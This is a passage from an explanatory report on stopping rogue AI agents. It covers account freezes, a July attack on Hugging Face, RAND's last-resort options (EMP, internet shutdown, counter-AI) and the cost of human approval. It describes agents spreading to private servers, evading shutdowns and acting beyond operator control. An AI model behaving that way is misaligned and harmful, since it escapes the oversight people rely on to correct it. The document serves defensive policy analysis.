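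Cloud companies are in the best position to act on a warning, because they can see unusual bills and close an account. Payment companies could notice and freeze an account that suddenly buys computing power from several suppliers. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can also freeze balances, which would affect agents that pay their own bills. But these companies don't usually look for uncontrolled AI, and the groups that do can't see the companies' data. *Signals in the Noise* therefore recommends formal data-sharing between them and calls for monitoring groups that aren't funded by the AI industry.

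Potential victims can protect themselves without knowing who runs an agent. In its analysis of the July attack, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take a person almost 150 hours, so defenders need AI to keep up. Andrew Ng cited this attack in favour of open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build AI defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

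### Last-resort options

A government facing a large attack by uncontrolled agents would first need to know where it came from. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants advised the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who was responsible was a key need, because the international response depended on it.

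Ordinary shutdowns might not be enough if agents had already spread around the world and posed an immediate, catastrophic threat. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three drastic measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone. Clark summarises them in *Import AI 436* and is pessimistic about all three.

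The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space to produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States at close to full strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The pulses would also disable power, food and medical systems, and another nuclear state might mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard. Its designers built it to survive damage, and Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible. Governments could instead disrupt the systems that direct traffic or translate website names into addresses. A capable agent might get around these disruptions more easily than the public could. Even a successful shutdown "would contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI", because copies on private servers could keep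 running and reconnect later.

The remaining option is to use specialised AI against the rogue agents. One version would spread between computers and use up the capacity the agents need, and would have a built-in off switch. Another would find and remove the agents. Clark doubts that narrow tools could do this, because to beat a very capable opponent they would probably need to be very capable themselves or have help from a trustworthy superintelligence. People would then have released a second powerful system onto the world's computers and would have to hope that the off switch worked.

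Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI system that has spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis is imperative. The study covers only these three options, and its scenario is far more extreme than anything that happened in 2026. A few copies on known servers would be much easier to deal with, which is a strong reason to find copies early.

### Which measures reach an unwilling operator

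Most of these measures depend on the operator's cooperation. The rest usually work only if the agent rents something, leaves a trace or attacks someone with good defences.

| Measure | Who has to act | Effect on an operator who refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, permitted addresses, spending limits | Operator | None |
| Human approval, activity records | Operator | None |
| Agent identities | Operators and websites | Some, if websites turn away unidentified agents |
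| Outside assessors | Developer | None unless a law requires them |
| Amodei's outline | Congress | Binds leading developers, but not people who run downloaded models |
| Closing or freezing accounts | Cloud and payment companies | Strong if the agent rents hardware or a model |
| Detection from public data | Independent monitors | Some, but weakest on private hardware |
| Better defences | Possible victims | Reduces the harm without stopping the agent |
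| Last-resort options | Governments | Uncertain, with enormous damage to everyone else |

A malicious operator who runs an open-weight model on a few private servers can avoid nearly all the measures in the upper half of the table. Society relies mainly on chip controls, ordinary police work and the defences of possible victims to stop such a person. The voluntary measures are still worthwhile because careless operators are probably much more common than malicious ones, and because the strongest models usually appear first inside companies that can supervise them.

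### Does supervision make agents too slow?

People use agents for their speed, and can supervise them without losing most of that benefit if they approve only the riskiest actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, approving all of them at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, or more than ten people's full-time work. Approving only the ten riskiest, at two minutes each, would take 20 minutes.

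The delay caused by requiring human approval depends mostly on how soon someone answers. Suppose a job would take a person 40 hours and an agent four, and three of the agent's steps need approval. If each approval takes 20 minutes, the agent finishes in five hours, still eight times as fast as the person. If each takes 12 hours because everyone has gone home, the agent needs 40 hours, as long as the person would. A company that wants both speed and safety must therefore keep someone on duty or plan the work so that agents can do other tasks while they wait.

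Too many requests can also make approval meaningless, because a person who sees a thousand requests a day is less likely to read them than one who sees ten. *Signals in the Noise* warns that people check agents less critically as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

Supervision takes time and effort. OpenAI reports that its response to the July incident took substantial engineering effort and significantly delayed its research. It paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. But OpenAI was adding protections in a hurry after earlier ones had failed, so its experience is a poor guide to how much time and effort they would take if a company had planned for them.

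A criminal who ignores these measures works a little faster, saving an hour in the five-hour example. Defenders can recover some of that time by letting their own agents take reversible steps without approval, such as blocking a suspicious connection, and requiring a person's approval only for steps that can't be undone.
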